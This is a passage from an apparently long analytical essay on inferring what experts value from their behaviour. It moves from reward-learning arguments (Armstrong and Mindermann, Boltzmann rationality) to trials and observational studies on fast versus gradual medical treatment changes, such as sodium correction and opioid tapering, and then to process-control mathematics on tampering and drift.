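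Armstrong also considers prejudices, which he defines as preferences that people would reject if they noticed them. His example is a pilot who unconsciously flies faster when Wagner is playing. The AI could offer to tell the pilot in advance, for a small price, what music will play. A pilot who really wanted to fly faster to Wagner would need this information to plan the trip, but one unaware of the effect would see no use for it. Another test is to describe the same acceleration once as "+2" and once as "the highest safe acceleration". If the pilot avoids it only under the first description, the reason may be a mistaken fear that the rocket will break apart.

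These tests work best when a mistake has visible results. A nurse who turns a pump up by accident will probably see the blood pressure rise and turn it back down. The tests are less useful for conditions like diabetes, where the doctor may see nothing to correct.

The test for bias also depends on the preference the AI is trying to infer. A commenter pointed out that a pilot who ignores the noise may think a small risk of hard braking is worth taking. With a 5 per cent risk of a 10-point penalty, the expected penalty is half a point, so the pilot is right to choose the faster approach if it saves a whole turn. An AI that overestimated the penalty would mistake this good judgment for overconfidence.

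### Should the AI copy the checklist?

Another commenter gave the example of human pilots who spend ten turns on a paper checklist before they move. The AI can make the same checks in one turn, and the commenter asked whether it should sit still for the other nine.

The reasoning that revealed the passenger's discomfort gives the wrong answer here. A quicker check would save the pilots nine turns, so the AI would infer that moving off early carries a penalty of at least 9 points. This apparent preference is much stronger than the 2/3 of a point it inferred for comfort, even though comfort is what people actually care about. A learner that assumes experts act for good reasons will infer a stronger preference from a habit that wastes more time.

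The checklist also shows that a real burden on an expert need not apply to the machine that replaces her. Pilots work slowly through a checklist because they have to read it. Likewise, if nurses adjust a drip rarely because each change takes up their time, a pump that adjusts itself need not do the same, but it should still make changes gradually if nurses do so because sudden changes harm patients.

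Armstrong replied that separating such habits from good performance was the next step, after getting the AI to copy people properly. He thought an AI that mistook some biases for values would waste a lot of effort but might not do terrible harm. That may be true of a slow rocket, but in intensive care a delay of ten steps can seriously harm the patient.

A commenter suggested that the AI report the limits it finds and ask about them. The commenter compared this to finding a shadow price, which in optimisation is how much relaxing a constraint by one unit would improve the best result. The AI could tell the pilots that they seem to treat avoiding hard acceleration as worth at least 2/3 of a turn, and ask whether the limit is real or "just a lack of creativity". The calculation shows which limits affect the trip and gives a minimum value for them, but someone still has to say whether they are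 real.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Perhaps the AI could answer it by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it could not. They divide a person into a reward function, R, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and biases:

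planner(R) = π

A learner that observes a person can learn at most the person's policy π. For any reward function, some planner would produce that policy. The table gives five explanations of the gentle pilot's behaviour that make the same predictions in every situation.

| What the pilot wants | How the pilot plans |
|---|---|
| A quick and comfortable trip | Well |
| A quick trip | Well, apart from a habit of accelerating gently |
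| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule whatever the goal |
| To take the action the rule prescribes | Picks the best action one step at a time |
| The slowest and least comfortable trip | As badly as possible |

New situations can narrow the range of p, but they can't separate these explanations, because each can account for whatever the pilot does next.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function. Any such program contains enough information to produce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The third and fourth explanations add only a line or so to the policy's program, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The fifth reverses both parts of the first, so it adds little more than two minus signs to the first's program.

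The sensible explanation is probably longer, they argue, because it also has to specify which choices are biased and by how much. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people would have to give the size of that effect separately for wine and chocolate.

The earlier steps are proved, assuming a reasonable programming language, but this last one is a conjecture. An objection comes from physics, where a few laws and a starting state may well be shorter than a list of everything that happens in the universe. Likewise, if human behaviour really comes from goals and planning, the sensible explanation might be the shortest way to produce it. But even then, the reversed version would be almost as short, so preferring simplicity would do little to stop a learner from getting the pilot's wishes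 backwards.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the AI needs a "normative assumption", a belief about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour that does not come from observing them. Goal completion already includes one, since it assumes the stated penalty for time is genuine. That makes the fifth explanation hard to defend, but not the second, because a pilot who values comfort and one who flies gently only out of habit both want to arrive quickly.

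A common assumption in this field is Boltzmann rationality: people sometimes choose badly, but they make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Under one version, the chance of choosing a trip falls by a factor of e for each point lower it scores. A given 10-turn trip with three hard accelerations would then occur e^(2−3p) times as often as the gentle trip. That ratio is 0.37 if p = 1 and 0.02 if p = 2, so a few hundred recordings could distinguish the two values. If p = 10, the ratio is less than one in a trillion, and the recordings would show only that the penalty is large.

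*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves that if an observer knows only that an agent's decisions become nearly as good as possible over time, the agent's behaviour generally reveals nothing beyond its preferred action in each state. If the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, it can also estimate how much worse the other actions are. But this model treats mistakes as random, so an observer using it will interpret a habit, which repeats the same mistake, as a preference.

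### False beliefs

Skalse and Abate also find that even slightly wrong assumptions about how actions affect the world can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. An expert may herself be wrong about those effects. Suppose the right dose for a patient is 8, but the nurse thinks the drug is twice as strong as it is. She gives 4, sees that half the gap in blood pressure remains, and raises the dose by 2. If she still hasn't corrected her belief, she then raises it by 1. Her doses are 4, 6 and 7, exactly as they would be if she had a squared penalty on change with λ = 1.

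She doesn't prefer small steps, and she would stop taking them if someone told her the drug's real strength. With an accurate monitor, she would probably notice her mistake after the first step, so this explanation is more plausible for drugs that act slowly.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine tested a method for inferring such beliefs. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game about firing thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. The researchers searched for the game physics that would have made the most sense of the players' actions, and found a version slower than the real game. A computer then worked out where each player expected an action to take the craft, and chose the action that would get it there in the real game.

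With this help, the players landed successfully more often, crashed less, and performed 84 actions a minute, compared with 18 without help. Someone who had only the recordings made without help might have concluded that players disliked switching thrusters. The assisted craft also moved about 30 per cent more slowly, so some of the increase may have come from having more time to react. The players were also people who found the game hard, not experts. Still, the experiment shows that a low rate of change can come from a mismatch between the controls and what a person expects of them.

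The method works only if the researchers know what the players want. They used nine landing sites and gave the algorithm the one each player was aiming for. With only one known goal, any action would fit the assumption that the player thought it led straight to the target. In a simulated test, Reddy and colleagues first inferred a user's beliefs from known tasks, then successfully inferred the reward in another task. A method that tried to infer both at once did much worse. Researchers could similarly give nurses simulated patients with explicit blood-pressure targets, then use the beliefs they infer to interpret hospital records.

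### What the expert saw

The nurse who gave 4, 6 and 7 may also have chosen the best dose each time, if the patient was getting worse and she could see it in his skin colour or breathing. A record of only the doses and a few vital signs would make her look slow to adjust. Economists routinely allow for this. Rawat and Rust explain that their models assume a person sees things that researchers don't, so a perfectly consistent rule can look random to researchers.

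Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple example. Doctors always choose treatment A for the 25 per cent of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for the rest. If the data omit blood pressure, an algorithm will infer that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

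Their method estimates how much information would have to be missing for the experts' decisions to make sense. It first fits a single reward function to all the records, then finds the smallest adjustment to that reward for each patient's stay that makes the recorded decisions look nearly optimal. In a navigation test, the average adjustment was 1.2 when the researchers hid one yes-or-no fact and 2.7 when they hid two independent ones.

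They then applied it to intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. Each hour, doctors could give a vasopressor, fluids, both or neither. An ordinary reward function based on all the recorded features matched 63 per cent of their decisions, and the adjustments raised this to 89 per cent. But when the researchers hid everything except the time, the adjustments raised the match from 55 to 90 per cent. The match is therefore weak evidence of anything, since adjustments tailored to each stay can explain most decisions whatever the record contains. The size of the adjustments is more informative. It fell from 13.7 with only the time to 5.6 with all the features, as we would expect if some of the apparent inconsistency came from missing information.

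Even this leaves habit as a possible explanation. The method assumes that doctors choose well, and an adjustment that lasts for a whole stay could reflect either something they saw at the bedside or their habit of leaving treatment alone. Benac and colleagues accept that the interpretation depends on whether one trusts the data or the doctors more. A designer can reduce this uncertainty by recording more of what doctors see, but a penalty on change would not supply the missing information.

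### Evidence that would help

The easiest way to get more evidence is to ask people. *Goal completion* suggests that the AI show people each feature it has guessed, especially when widely different weights would fit their behaviour equally well. The study of emergency surgery found that experts leave out many of their decisions when they describe their work, but they may still recognise a reason when someone suggests it. A pilot who would never think to mention acceleration can probably say whether hard braking bothers the passenger.

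What people say they want can mislead too. A pilot who has always used the checklist may sincerely defend all ten of its turns, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change what people say they value. It may help to ask how the pilot decided as well as what the pilot wants. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice calls Bob's bet either to win his money or to flatter him by losing. If she decided by working out the odds from her cards, she probably wants the money.

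Urgent cases can give a much better estimate of p. If the pilot loses c points per turn instead of 1, the gentle trip is best only when p is above 2c/3. A pilot with p = 10 will therefore fly gently when each turn loses 14 points, but will use three hard accelerations when each turn loses 16. Seeing both trips would put p between 9.3 and 10.7. Armstrong suggests using emergencies in a similar way to learn how much worse an acceleration of 3 is than one of 2, since the expert uses neither on ordinary trips.

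People may also drop a habit in an emergency. A doctor who raises a dose sharply when a patient collapses evidently doesn't think sharp increases are always wrong, but her response doesn't show whether her small steps on an ordinary day are worth the delay.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists observations from additional environments as one way to make an inferred reward more precise. In the rocket world, suppose the ship is two squares from the station and approaching at a speed of 2. Braking by 2 docks it in one turn, while braking gently makes it overshoot and come back, which takes four turns. If the pilot still brakes gently, their penalty for hard braking must be at least 3 points. Trips that start from rest could not show this.

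The most useful variation is to remove the supposed reason for being gentle. If the pilot cares about the passenger's comfort, the pilot should fly an empty rocket hard and arrive in 9 turns. A pilot who still takes 12 turns probably has a habit, or some other reason nobody has identified. For a nurse, the equivalent would be a simulated patient, where she knows exactly how the patient responds to the drug and knows that a sudden change cannot do harm. The related reversal tests check whether a preference for the present level persists when the reasons for it change.

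Researchers can also study the passenger directly. By watching the pilot, the AI can learn only what the pilot believes about the passenger's discomfort, and the pilot could be wrong. Similarly, a trial can show whether a sudden change of dose harms patients, even if nobody ever discovers why nurses make small changes.

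## Medical evidence on gradual and rapid change

Several randomised trials have compared fast and slow changes of treatment, though mostly with treatments other than vasopressors. Their results need careful reading because the faster group usually differs in more than speed. Suppose one clinic raises a dose from 0 to 8 in two weeks and tests patients' blood every week, while another raises it to 3 over six months and tests twice. If the first clinic's patients do better, the faster increase, the higher final dose or the closer monitoring may be responsible. A trial would show that speed itself does harm only if both groups reached the same dose under the same monitoring and the faster group did worse.

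### Trials in which speed did better

Doctors usually start heart-failure drugs at low doses and raise them over months, because the drugs can lower blood pressure too far or strain the kidneys. The STRONG-HF trial (Mebazaa et al., 2022) assigned 1,078 patients hospitalised with acute heart failure to either usual care or a much faster increase. Doctors treating the fast group aimed for half the recommended doses before discharge and the full doses two weeks later. Within 180 days, 15.2 per cent of the fast group had died or returned to hospital with heart failure, compared with 23.3 per cent of the usual-care group.

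The two groups also ended up on different doses. After 90 days, about half of the fast group were taking the full dose of a beta-blocker, one of the drugs involved, compared with 4 per cent of the other group. The fast group had also made about five clinic visits instead of one. Staff still raised their doses in steps, and examined them and tested their blood a week after each increase. The trial is strong evidence against therapeutic inertia, but it cannot show whether reaching the full dose in two weeks is better than reaching it in three months.

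Trials of weaning from a ventilator avoid the problem of different final doses, since every patient has to end up breathing without the machine. In 1995 Esteban and colleagues studied 546 patients whose doctors thought they were ready for weaning, and had each try to breathe without help for two hours. Of these, 130 struggled, and the researchers randomly assigned them to four methods. In two, staff lowered the machine's support in steps at least twice a day, reducing either the number of breaths it supplied or the pressure it added. In the other two, staff took patients off the support once or several times a day to see whether they could manage. Weaning took a median of 5 days when staff reduced the number of breaths, 4 days when they reduced the pressure, and 3 days with either schedule of breathing trials.

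A breathing trial directly tests whether the patient still needs the machine, whereas if staff lower support in steps, the patient may be ready to breathe alone days before the last step. A failed trial also does little harm, because staff can reconnect the patient at once. But the details of each protocol probably matter, since a 1994 study of 109 patients by Brochard and colleagues had found that gradually lowering pressure support was quicker than breathing trials.

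Smokers in a 2016 trial by Lindson-Hawley and colleagues were more likely to quit if they were assigned to stop abruptly than if they were assigned to cut down first. The trial randomly assigned 697 smokers either to stop on a set day without cutting down or to cut down by 75 per cent over the two weeks before that day. Four weeks after it, 49.0 per cent of the abrupt group were not smoking, compared with 39.2 per cent of the gradual group. After six months, the figures were 22.0 and 15.5 per cent. Fewer people in the gradual group made a serious attempt to stop, possibly because cutting down gave them more time to give up on the plan.

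Everyone in this trial had nicotine patches, so the people who stopped smoking abruptly changed their habit quickly while their nicotine intake fell more slowly. The trial's result also did not hold up as a general rule. In a 2019 Cochrane review, Lindson and colleagues pooled 22 studies with 9,219 participants and found that people who cut down first were as likely to succeed as people who stopped at once.

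### Withdrawing drugs the body has adapted to

The case for gradual change should be stronger when the body has adjusted to a drug. Suddenly stopping an opioid after months of use causes withdrawal symptoms. Tolerance also fades, so a patient who later goes back to the old dose can overdose. Doctors therefore taper opioids, lowering the dose in stages.

Most of the research on opioid tapering compares it with an unchanged dose rather than comparing slow and fast tapers. Physician's Weekly reports a study by Agnoli and colleagues of more than 100,000 patients on stable, high doses. Overdoses occurred at an adjusted rate of 9.3 per 100 person-years after a taper, compared with 5.5 in periods without one. In *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*, Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022) followed 19,377 patients for up to two years after their taper began.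 In the second year, overdose or withdrawal was still 1.57 times as frequent as before the taper, and mental health crises 1.52 times.

An increase in risk that lasts after the body has adjusted to the lower dose suggests that the speed of the reduction was not the only danger. The lower dose itself may have been a problem, perhaps because pain returned, or whatever led doctors to taper may also have put the patients at risk.

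Abrupt stopping did not look clearly worse than tapering, either, in *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change*, which examined 415,123 periods of stable treatment. Compared with a stable dose, tapering was associated with a small increase in overdose or suicide, while abrupt stopping showed no significant difference. Other studies linked dose reduction to fewer overdoses. In *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose*, an initial cut of 20 to 40 per cent was associated with a much lower risk of overdose (hazard ratio 0.40). *Opioid Tapering and Opioid Overdose, Opioid Use Disorder, and Mortality* (Yang, Prajapati and colleagues, 2025) studied Americans aged 65 and over. Those who tapered rapidly had fewer overdoses than those on a steady dose but were more likely to die of any cause, according to a summary in I.M. Matters'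 *Opioid dose escalation, rapid tapering associated with all-cause mortality in older patients* (2025).

A study cited in the US CDC's opioid guideline (2022) may help explain the conflict. Patients who stopped taking opioids for at least three months had about half the risk of overdose, but patients whose dose kept varying had a higher risk. Repeatedly lowering and raising a dose may therefore be more dangerous than keeping it steady or completing a reduction.

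Larger syntheses have not settled how fast to taper opioids. Dhillon, Gou and colleagues, in *Does Opioid Tapering Reduce Long-Term Opioid-Related Harms*, gathered 15 observational studies with 826,726 participants, but 14 of them relied on administrative data, which seldom show why a doctor decided to taper. Hill, Maden and colleagues begin their 2026 review, *Interventions to safely and effectively reduce (taper) use of opioids*, from the position that evidence does not support long-term opioids for chronic pain unrelated to cancer, so a patient's eventual dose is less in dispute than how to reach it. The National Academies' *Veterans, Prescription Opioids and Benzodiazepines, and Mortality, 2007–2019* (2025) noted that there was little research on the best speed. The advice to taper slowly rests more on what doctors know about withdrawal than on comparisons between fast and slow tapers.

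Antidepressants have better trials. In 2021 Lewis and colleagues published one with 478 patients who felt well enough to consider stopping. Half continued, and half stopped after a taper that usually lasted about two months. Within a year, 56 per cent of those who stopped had relapsed, against 39 per cent of those who continued. Tapering therefore did not remove the added risk of relapse from stopping the drug.

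Speed also seems to matter. A December 2025 synthesis by Zaccoletti and colleagues combined 76 randomised trials with a total of 17,379 participants. People who tapered over more than four weeks with psychological support relapsed about as rarely as people who stayed on the drug. This approach prevented roughly one relapse for every five people compared with stopping abruptly or quickly. Some of the benefit must come from the support rather than the slow taper. Withdrawal can cause low mood, anxiety and poor sleep, so researchers may also count some withdrawal reactions after a fast stop as relapses.

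Equal cuts in dose do not always produce equal changes in effect. Suppose a dose of d milligrams of a drug occupies a share d/(d + 5) of its targets in the brain. Cutting the dose from 20 mg to 10 mg lowers occupancy from 80 to 67 per cent, while cutting it from 10 mg to zero lowers occupancy from 67 per cent to zero. Antidepressants follow a curve of roughly this shape, so some psychiatrists recommend smaller and smaller cuts as the dose nears zero. A penalty on the change in milligrams would be the same for both 10 mg cuts.

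### Low sodium and the fear of nerve damage

The longest-running dispute over speed concerns hyponatraemia, or low blood sodium. A normal level is 135 to 145 millimoles per litre, and doctors generally call 120 or below severe. Current guidelines limit how much a patient's sodium may rise in a day.

Gankam Kengne (2023), in *Adaptation of the Brain to Hyponatremia and Its Clinical Implications*, explains why raising low blood sodium quickly can damage the brain. When blood sodium falls, water moves into the brain's cells and the brain swells. Within minutes the cells begin to release potassium and chloride, and over about two days they also shed organic molecules such as taurine. This brings the brain's water content roughly back to normal. If doctors then raise the sodium quickly, water leaves the cells before they can replace what they shed. Supporting cells called astrocytes die, and nerve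 fibres lose their insulating layer of myelin. The resulting condition, osmotic demyelination syndrome, can leave a patient unable to speak, swallow or move, though up to half of patients recover significantly.

Animal experiments support this account. *Clinical Resolution of Osmotic Demyelination Syndrome following Overcorrection of Severe Hyponatremia* cites studies in which rapid correction did no damage if sodium had been low for less than a day, but caused fatal demyelination if it had been low for more than two days. The treatment was the same, so the harm depended on how far the brain had adapted to low sodium. This is about the clearest case in medicine of change itself doing damage, because the patient needs a normal sodium level.

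Doctors sometimes have to raise sodium quickly. If it has fallen suddenly and the brain is swelling, the patient immediately needs a rise of 5 or 6 mmol/L, which is usually enough to keep the swelling from forcing brain tissue out of place. A doctor can raise sodium by 6 mmol/L in an hour and then hold it there for the rest of the day. This stays within a limit of 8 mmol/L per day, but a cap on the hourly change would forbid it.

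Reis, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), in *Overcorrection of severe hyponatremia, osmotic demyelination syndrome, and mortality*, describe how the limit on raising sodium became stricter. Experts once recommended about 1 unit an hour, which would be about 24 a day, and later less than 12 a day. The American guidelines of 2013 set a limit of 8 a day for patients at high risk of demyelination, with a target of 6.

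### Higher mortality after slow correction

Several large studies of hospital records have since found that patients whose sodium rose slowly were more likely to die. *Severe Hyponatremia Correction, Mortality, and Central Pontine Myelinolysis* (2023) covered 3,274 patients at two academic hospitals in Boston. The largest study, described in Kaiser Permanente's *Faster sodium correction tied to improved outcomes in patients with low sodium*, included 13,988 adults from a US health system. EBSCO's *Severe Hyponatremia* gives their death rates. Reis and colleagues studied 362 patients in Brazil.

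The table shows the share of patients who died, with the rise in sodium over 24 hours in brackets. The Kaiser Permanente figures are for deaths within 90 days, and the others are for deaths in hospital.

| Cohort | Slowest | Middle | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 13% (under 6) | 8% (6 to 10) | 5% (over 10) |
| Kaiser Permanente | 24% (under 8) | 14% (8 to 12) | 8% (over 12) |
| Brazil | 32.4% (8 or less) | | 16.4% (mostly over 8) |

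*Correction Rates and Clinical Outcomes in Hospitalized Adults With Severe Hyponatremia* (2025) pooled 16 cohorts with 11,811 patients. Rapid correction was associated with 32 fewer hospital deaths per 1,000 patients than slow correction, and 221 fewer than very slow correction. The second figure is hard to believe as an effect of treatment, because it would mean that raising sodium a few units a day faster saved more than one patient in five.

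Demyelination was rare in all of these studies. NEJM Journal Watch reports on 7,600 Swedish patients, about half of whose sodium rose by more than 8 in 24 hours. Seven patients developed demyelination, six of them after the faster rise. The rate was about 1.6 cases per 1,000 with fast correction and 0.3 with slow, a difference of 1.3. If even a tenth of the 32 deaths per 1,000 in the pooled analysis were due to slow correction, the speed limit would cause more deaths than it prevents cases of demyelination.

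This comparison may understate the danger of rapid correction, since doctors were presumably most careful with the patients at highest risk. Demyelination can also occur without rapid correction. In the Boston study, sodium had risen by 8 or less a day in five of the seven patients with demyelination. *Rate of Sodium Correction and Osmotic Demyelination Syndrome in Severe Hyponatremia* found 29 cases among 6,032 patients. Of the 28 with full data, 17 had followed rapid correction, and 25 had at least one known risk factor, such as alcohol use disorder, low potassium or a starting sodium below 105. A strict limit for patients with these risk factors and a looser one for the rest might prevent most of the damage with less delay, though nobody has tested this approach against the present rule.

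### Why the sickest patients correct slowly

Rondon-Berrios and Sterns (2024) argue in *Hyponatremia Correction Rates and Mortality* that illness explains both the slow correction and the deaths. In advanced heart failure, cirrhosis or cancer, the body keeps producing a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water, so sodium rises slowly whatever doctors do, and these patients often die. If sodium is low because of dehydration or a drug, removing the cause lets the kidneys pass the extra water, and sodium can rise quickly unintentionally. Only 12 per cent of the Boston patients received concentrated saline, the treatment for raising sodium quickly.

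Differences in how ill the patients are could have a large effect on each group's death rate. Suppose the speed of change makes no difference, and 30 per cent of very ill patients die compared with 5 per cent of the others. If 60 per cent of the slow group and 20 per cent of the fast group are very ill, 20 per cent of the slow group will die, compared with 10 per cent of the fast group.

Researchers try to remove this bias by propensity weighting, which gives some patients more weight so that the groups match on everything in the records. In the Boston study, this removed the apparent benefit of correcting by more than 10 a day, but patients who corrected by less than 6 still did worse than the middle group. In the Brazilian study, the benefit of faster correction remained. *Faster Sodium Correction Linked to Lower Mortality in Severe Hyponatremia* (Dali, 2026) reports that, after adjustment,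 fast correction at Kaiser Permanente was associated with a risk of death or delayed neurological complications 9.0 percentage points lower than slow correction. Before adjustment, the gap in deaths alone was 16 points. Adjustment seems to have removed much of the difference, and frailty or a doctor's judgment that a patient was dying might explain some of what remains.

How patients died is perhaps the best evidence against a large effect of slow correction on mortality. If it killed them, many should have died with swollen brains and very low sodium. Rondon-Berrios and Sterns point out that most had normal or nearly normal sodium when they died. In the Boston study, brain swelling contributed to only one recorded death, that of a marathon runner whose sodium had fallen suddenly. Reis and colleagues reviewed the charts of the patients who died in Brazil and found no direct link between the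 deaths and the speed of correction.

Nagase, Imaizumi and colleagues (2026), in *Key predictors of mortality in profound hyponatremia beyond the correction rate*, studied 546 patients in Japan, of whom 18 per cent died. Patients with the lowest starting sodium, 110 or below, were the least likely to die. Their death rate was 11.6 per cent, compared with 20.4 per cent for those between 116 and 120, perhaps because the milder cases were mostly a sign of serious disease. A machine-learning model ranked the speed of correction 14th among 59 predictors of death and the number of sodium tests eighth, with fewer tests predicting more deaths. The ranking does not show what would happen if doctors changed any of these factors, but it suggests that studies of correction speed may partly be measuring how closely staff watched their patients.

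### What the sodium trials tested

Refardt and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial, *A Randomized Trial of Targeted Hyponatremia Correction in Hospitalized Patients*, at nine European centres. They randomly assigned 2,173 patients with sodium below 130 to routine care or to a programme in which a specialist team looked for the cause and reviewed treatment every day. The team increased treatment if sodium had risen by less than 2 in a day and stopped it if it had risen by more than 12. Within 30 days, 20.5 per cent of the programme group had died or returned to hospital, compared with 21.8 per cent of the routine-care group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

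The trial hardly tested the effect of correction speed, because the maximum rise in sodium averaged 10.0 in the programme group and 8.7 in the other. The groups differed mainly in that staff followed the programme group more closely and brought more of its patients to a normal sodium level (60.4 per cent compared with 46.2). Only 6.2 per cent of all the patients had severe hyponatraemia, and the trial excluded anyone with severe symptoms who needed immediate correction.

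The result fits a real benefit from normal sodium about as well as it fits no benefit. In both groups, patients who left hospital with normal sodium had lower odds of death or readmission (odds ratio 0.74), a difference of about 5 percentage points at these rates. The programme raised the share who left with normal sodium by 19 points, so even if the whole association were causal, the expected benefit would be only about 1 point. Refardt and colleagues observed a benefit of 1.3 points, with a margin of error from a 4.9-point benefit to a 2.2-point harm.

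A smaller trial in South Korea compared rapid bursts of concentrated saline with a slow, continuous drip in 178 patients with symptoms of low sodium. Sodium rose too far in 17 per cent of patients given bursts and 24 per cent of those given the drip, a difference that could be due to chance. The bursts therefore did not make sodium rise more abruptly over the day, perhaps because staff checked the level between them.

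Experts still disagree about what doctors should do in the meantime. *Treatment Guidelines for Hyponatremia: Stay the Course* (2023) defends the existing limits. In *Hyponatremia, Observational Studies, and Changing Practice* (2026), the physician Adam Cifu thinks the studies justify a trial but not yet a change of practice. He also suspects that fear of doing harm has shaped the standard of care. Omission bias usually arises in situations like this one, where people tend to blame a long hospital stay on the disease and demyelination on the doctor.

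The same kind of data can also favour slow correction. *Relationship between Rate of Hypernatremia Correction and Outcomes in Hospitalized Patients* examined 37,913 adults whose sodium was too high. Those whose sodium fell slowly were less likely to die in hospital, though the study has the same weakness as the studies of low sodium.

A policy trained on the low-sodium records with a reward for survival would probably learn to raise sodium quickly, because patients whose sodium rose quickly survived more often. But if the patients' own kidneys produced the rise, doctors who use concentrated saline to produce a similar rise may not get the same outcome. Smoothing such a policy might make it safer, but would not correct the error of treating the quick rise as the cause of survival.

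### A learned policy that started earlier

The same difficulty affects OVISS, a study by Kalimouttou and colleagues. Its learned rule gave vasopressin to far more patients than doctors did, and agreement with the rule was associated with lower mortality (adjusted odds ratio 0.81). The rule started vasopressin slightly earlier, at a median of 4 hours after shock began compared with 5 for doctors, though in one of the three outside datasets it started later than they did. Each hour it chose only whether to start the drug, so the study didn't test how quickly to raise the dose or how to withdraw it.

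Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that doctors who gave vasopressin early may have been monitoring their patients more closely. They calculated that a hidden factor could explain the whole association if it raised both the chance of agreeing with the rule and the chance of survival by about 46 per cent. The records did not show where the infection was or how soon doctors dealt with its source, and either could matter a great deal in sepsis.

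The result also depended on choices that have little to do with medicine. It lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour steps instead of one-hour ones, or gave the parts of the reward equal weight. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 moved the odds ratio to 0.91, with a margin of error from 0.79 to 1.11. That change reduces the weight of a reward received 24 hours later from 79 to 29 per cent, but a real benefit of early treatment should not depend so much on it.

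The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review by intensive-care doctors, questions the reward used in training, which gave 1 point for each hour of survival and took away 20 for death. Without the reward's other points, a patient who recovers enough to leave intensive care after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies there after 44. The review also notes that training did not penalise actions that doctors had never taken in a similar state, and that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths. Those trials may have treated patients too late, as supporters of early vasopressin argue, but only a trial of the rule itself could show that.

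### When gradual change helps

The treatments differ in several ways that could explain why speed helps in one and harms in another.

| Change | Has the body adapted to the present state? | When harm shows | Can staff undo it? | Harm from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of breathing alone | Partly, as muscles weaken | Minutes to hours | Yes, by reconnecting the patient | More days on the ventilator |
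| More heart-failure drugs | Partly | Days to weeks | Usually, by lowering the dose | Death or readmission |
| Less opioid | Yes | Days, perhaps years | Partly, but tolerance has fallen | Longer exposure to the drug's risks |
| Higher blood sodium | Yes, after about two days | 2 to 6 days | Only soon afterwards | Disputed, except in emergencies |
| More norepinephrine | Little | Minutes | Usually, within minutes | Damage to organs |

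The body's adaptation to its current state is the best reason to think that change itself does harm, but it does not determine how fast a change should be. Smokers' bodies have adapted to nicotine, yet many smokers can stop abruptly, since withdrawal is unpleasant rather than dangerous and nicotine patches ease it. Gradual change is also justified only if rapid change would do more harm than delay. A patient whose brain is swelling from low sodium needs some sodium at once, even if a full correction that day would be dangerous.

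Doctors can learn from small steps only if harm shows soon enough for them to adjust. With norepinephrine, a nurse sees the effect of one step before she takes the next. With sodium, a patient who goes from 112 to 136 mmol/L at 8 mmol/L a day reaches a normal level in three days, which may be before the first sign of nerve damage. Watching for symptoms would not protect him, so doctors need to set a limit in advance and test his blood often to enforce it. If a test shows that sodium has risen too far, they can lower it again. Gankam Kengne says this helps within 24 to 48 hours.

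To keep a patient's sodium rising slowly, staff may have to change treatment suddenly. If the patient's kidneys start to pass large amounts of water, staff may need to stop the saline, give water through a drip and add a drug that makes the kidneys retain water. A policy penalised for changing treatment would be slower to make these changes. For sodium, a designer should instead penalise the rise in the patient's blood level over any 24 hours, and let the policy change the drip as abruptly as necessary.

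## Evidence from process control and automatic controllers

Factories provide a clearer test than hospitals of when to leave something alone, because engineers can often measure how much a process varies on its own. For example, a bottle-filling machine slightly overfills some bottles and slightly underfills others even if nobody adjusts it. An operator who resets the machine after every bottle is reacting to chance, and the harm this does can be calculated with simple algebra.

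### Correcting for chance

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming used a funnel to teach that a stable process is best left alone. Someone drops marbles through the funnel at a mark on a table, and each marble comes to rest some way from the point below the funnel. Quality America's *Tampering effects and diagnosis* lists four rules for aiming. The best rule for a stable process is to point the funnel at the mark and never move it, but many people would move it after each drop to cancel the last miss.

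Let u_t be the funnel's distance from the mark at drop t, and let ε_t be the random distance the marble strays, with an average of 0 and a variance of σ². The miss is then

y_t = u_t + ε_t

Cancelling the whole miss moves the funnel to u_t − y_t, which equals −ε_t. The next miss is therefore

y_{t+1} = ε_{t+1} − ε_t

With the funnel fixed over the mark, the variance of the miss is σ². If the funnel is moved after each drop to correct for the last miss, each new miss combines the independent random errors of the current marble and the previous one. The variance is then 2σ², and a typical miss is about 41 per cent larger.

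Smaller corrections do less harm. If the person cancels only a fraction G of each miss, the variance settles at 2σ²/(2 − G), which is 1.33σ² when G is 1/2 and 1.11σ² when G is 1/5. But if the process is stable, any correction increases the variance.

Reshef, in *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement*, defines tampering as making harmful changes in reaction to chance events. A nurse who adjusted a drip after every random fluctuation on the monitor would be tampering. In Deming's funnel experiment, the case for leaving the funnel alone assumes that it already points at the mark. If it hangs 5 cm to the left, someone should move it once, to correct for the average miss over many drops.

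### When the process drifts

Most real processes also drift. Tools wear down, the weather changes and patients get better or worse, so an error that nobody corrects can keep growing. Suppose the true distance from target, x_t, changes by a random amount η_t at each step, with variance d². The operator sees only y_t = x_t + ε_t, where the noise in the reading has variance n², and corrects a fraction G of it:

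x_{t+1} = (1 − G)x_t − Gε_t + η_{t+1}

The variance of x settles where the variance on the two sides is equal, which gives

V = (G²n² + d²) / (G(2 − G))

A larger G removes drift sooner but lets in more noise. Let r = d²/n², the ratio of drift to noise. Setting the derivative of V to zero gives G² + rG − r = 0, so the best fraction is

G = ( √(r² + 4r) − r ) / 2

The table gives the variance of the output y, with the noise variance n² set to 1. The last column is for a process that starts on target.

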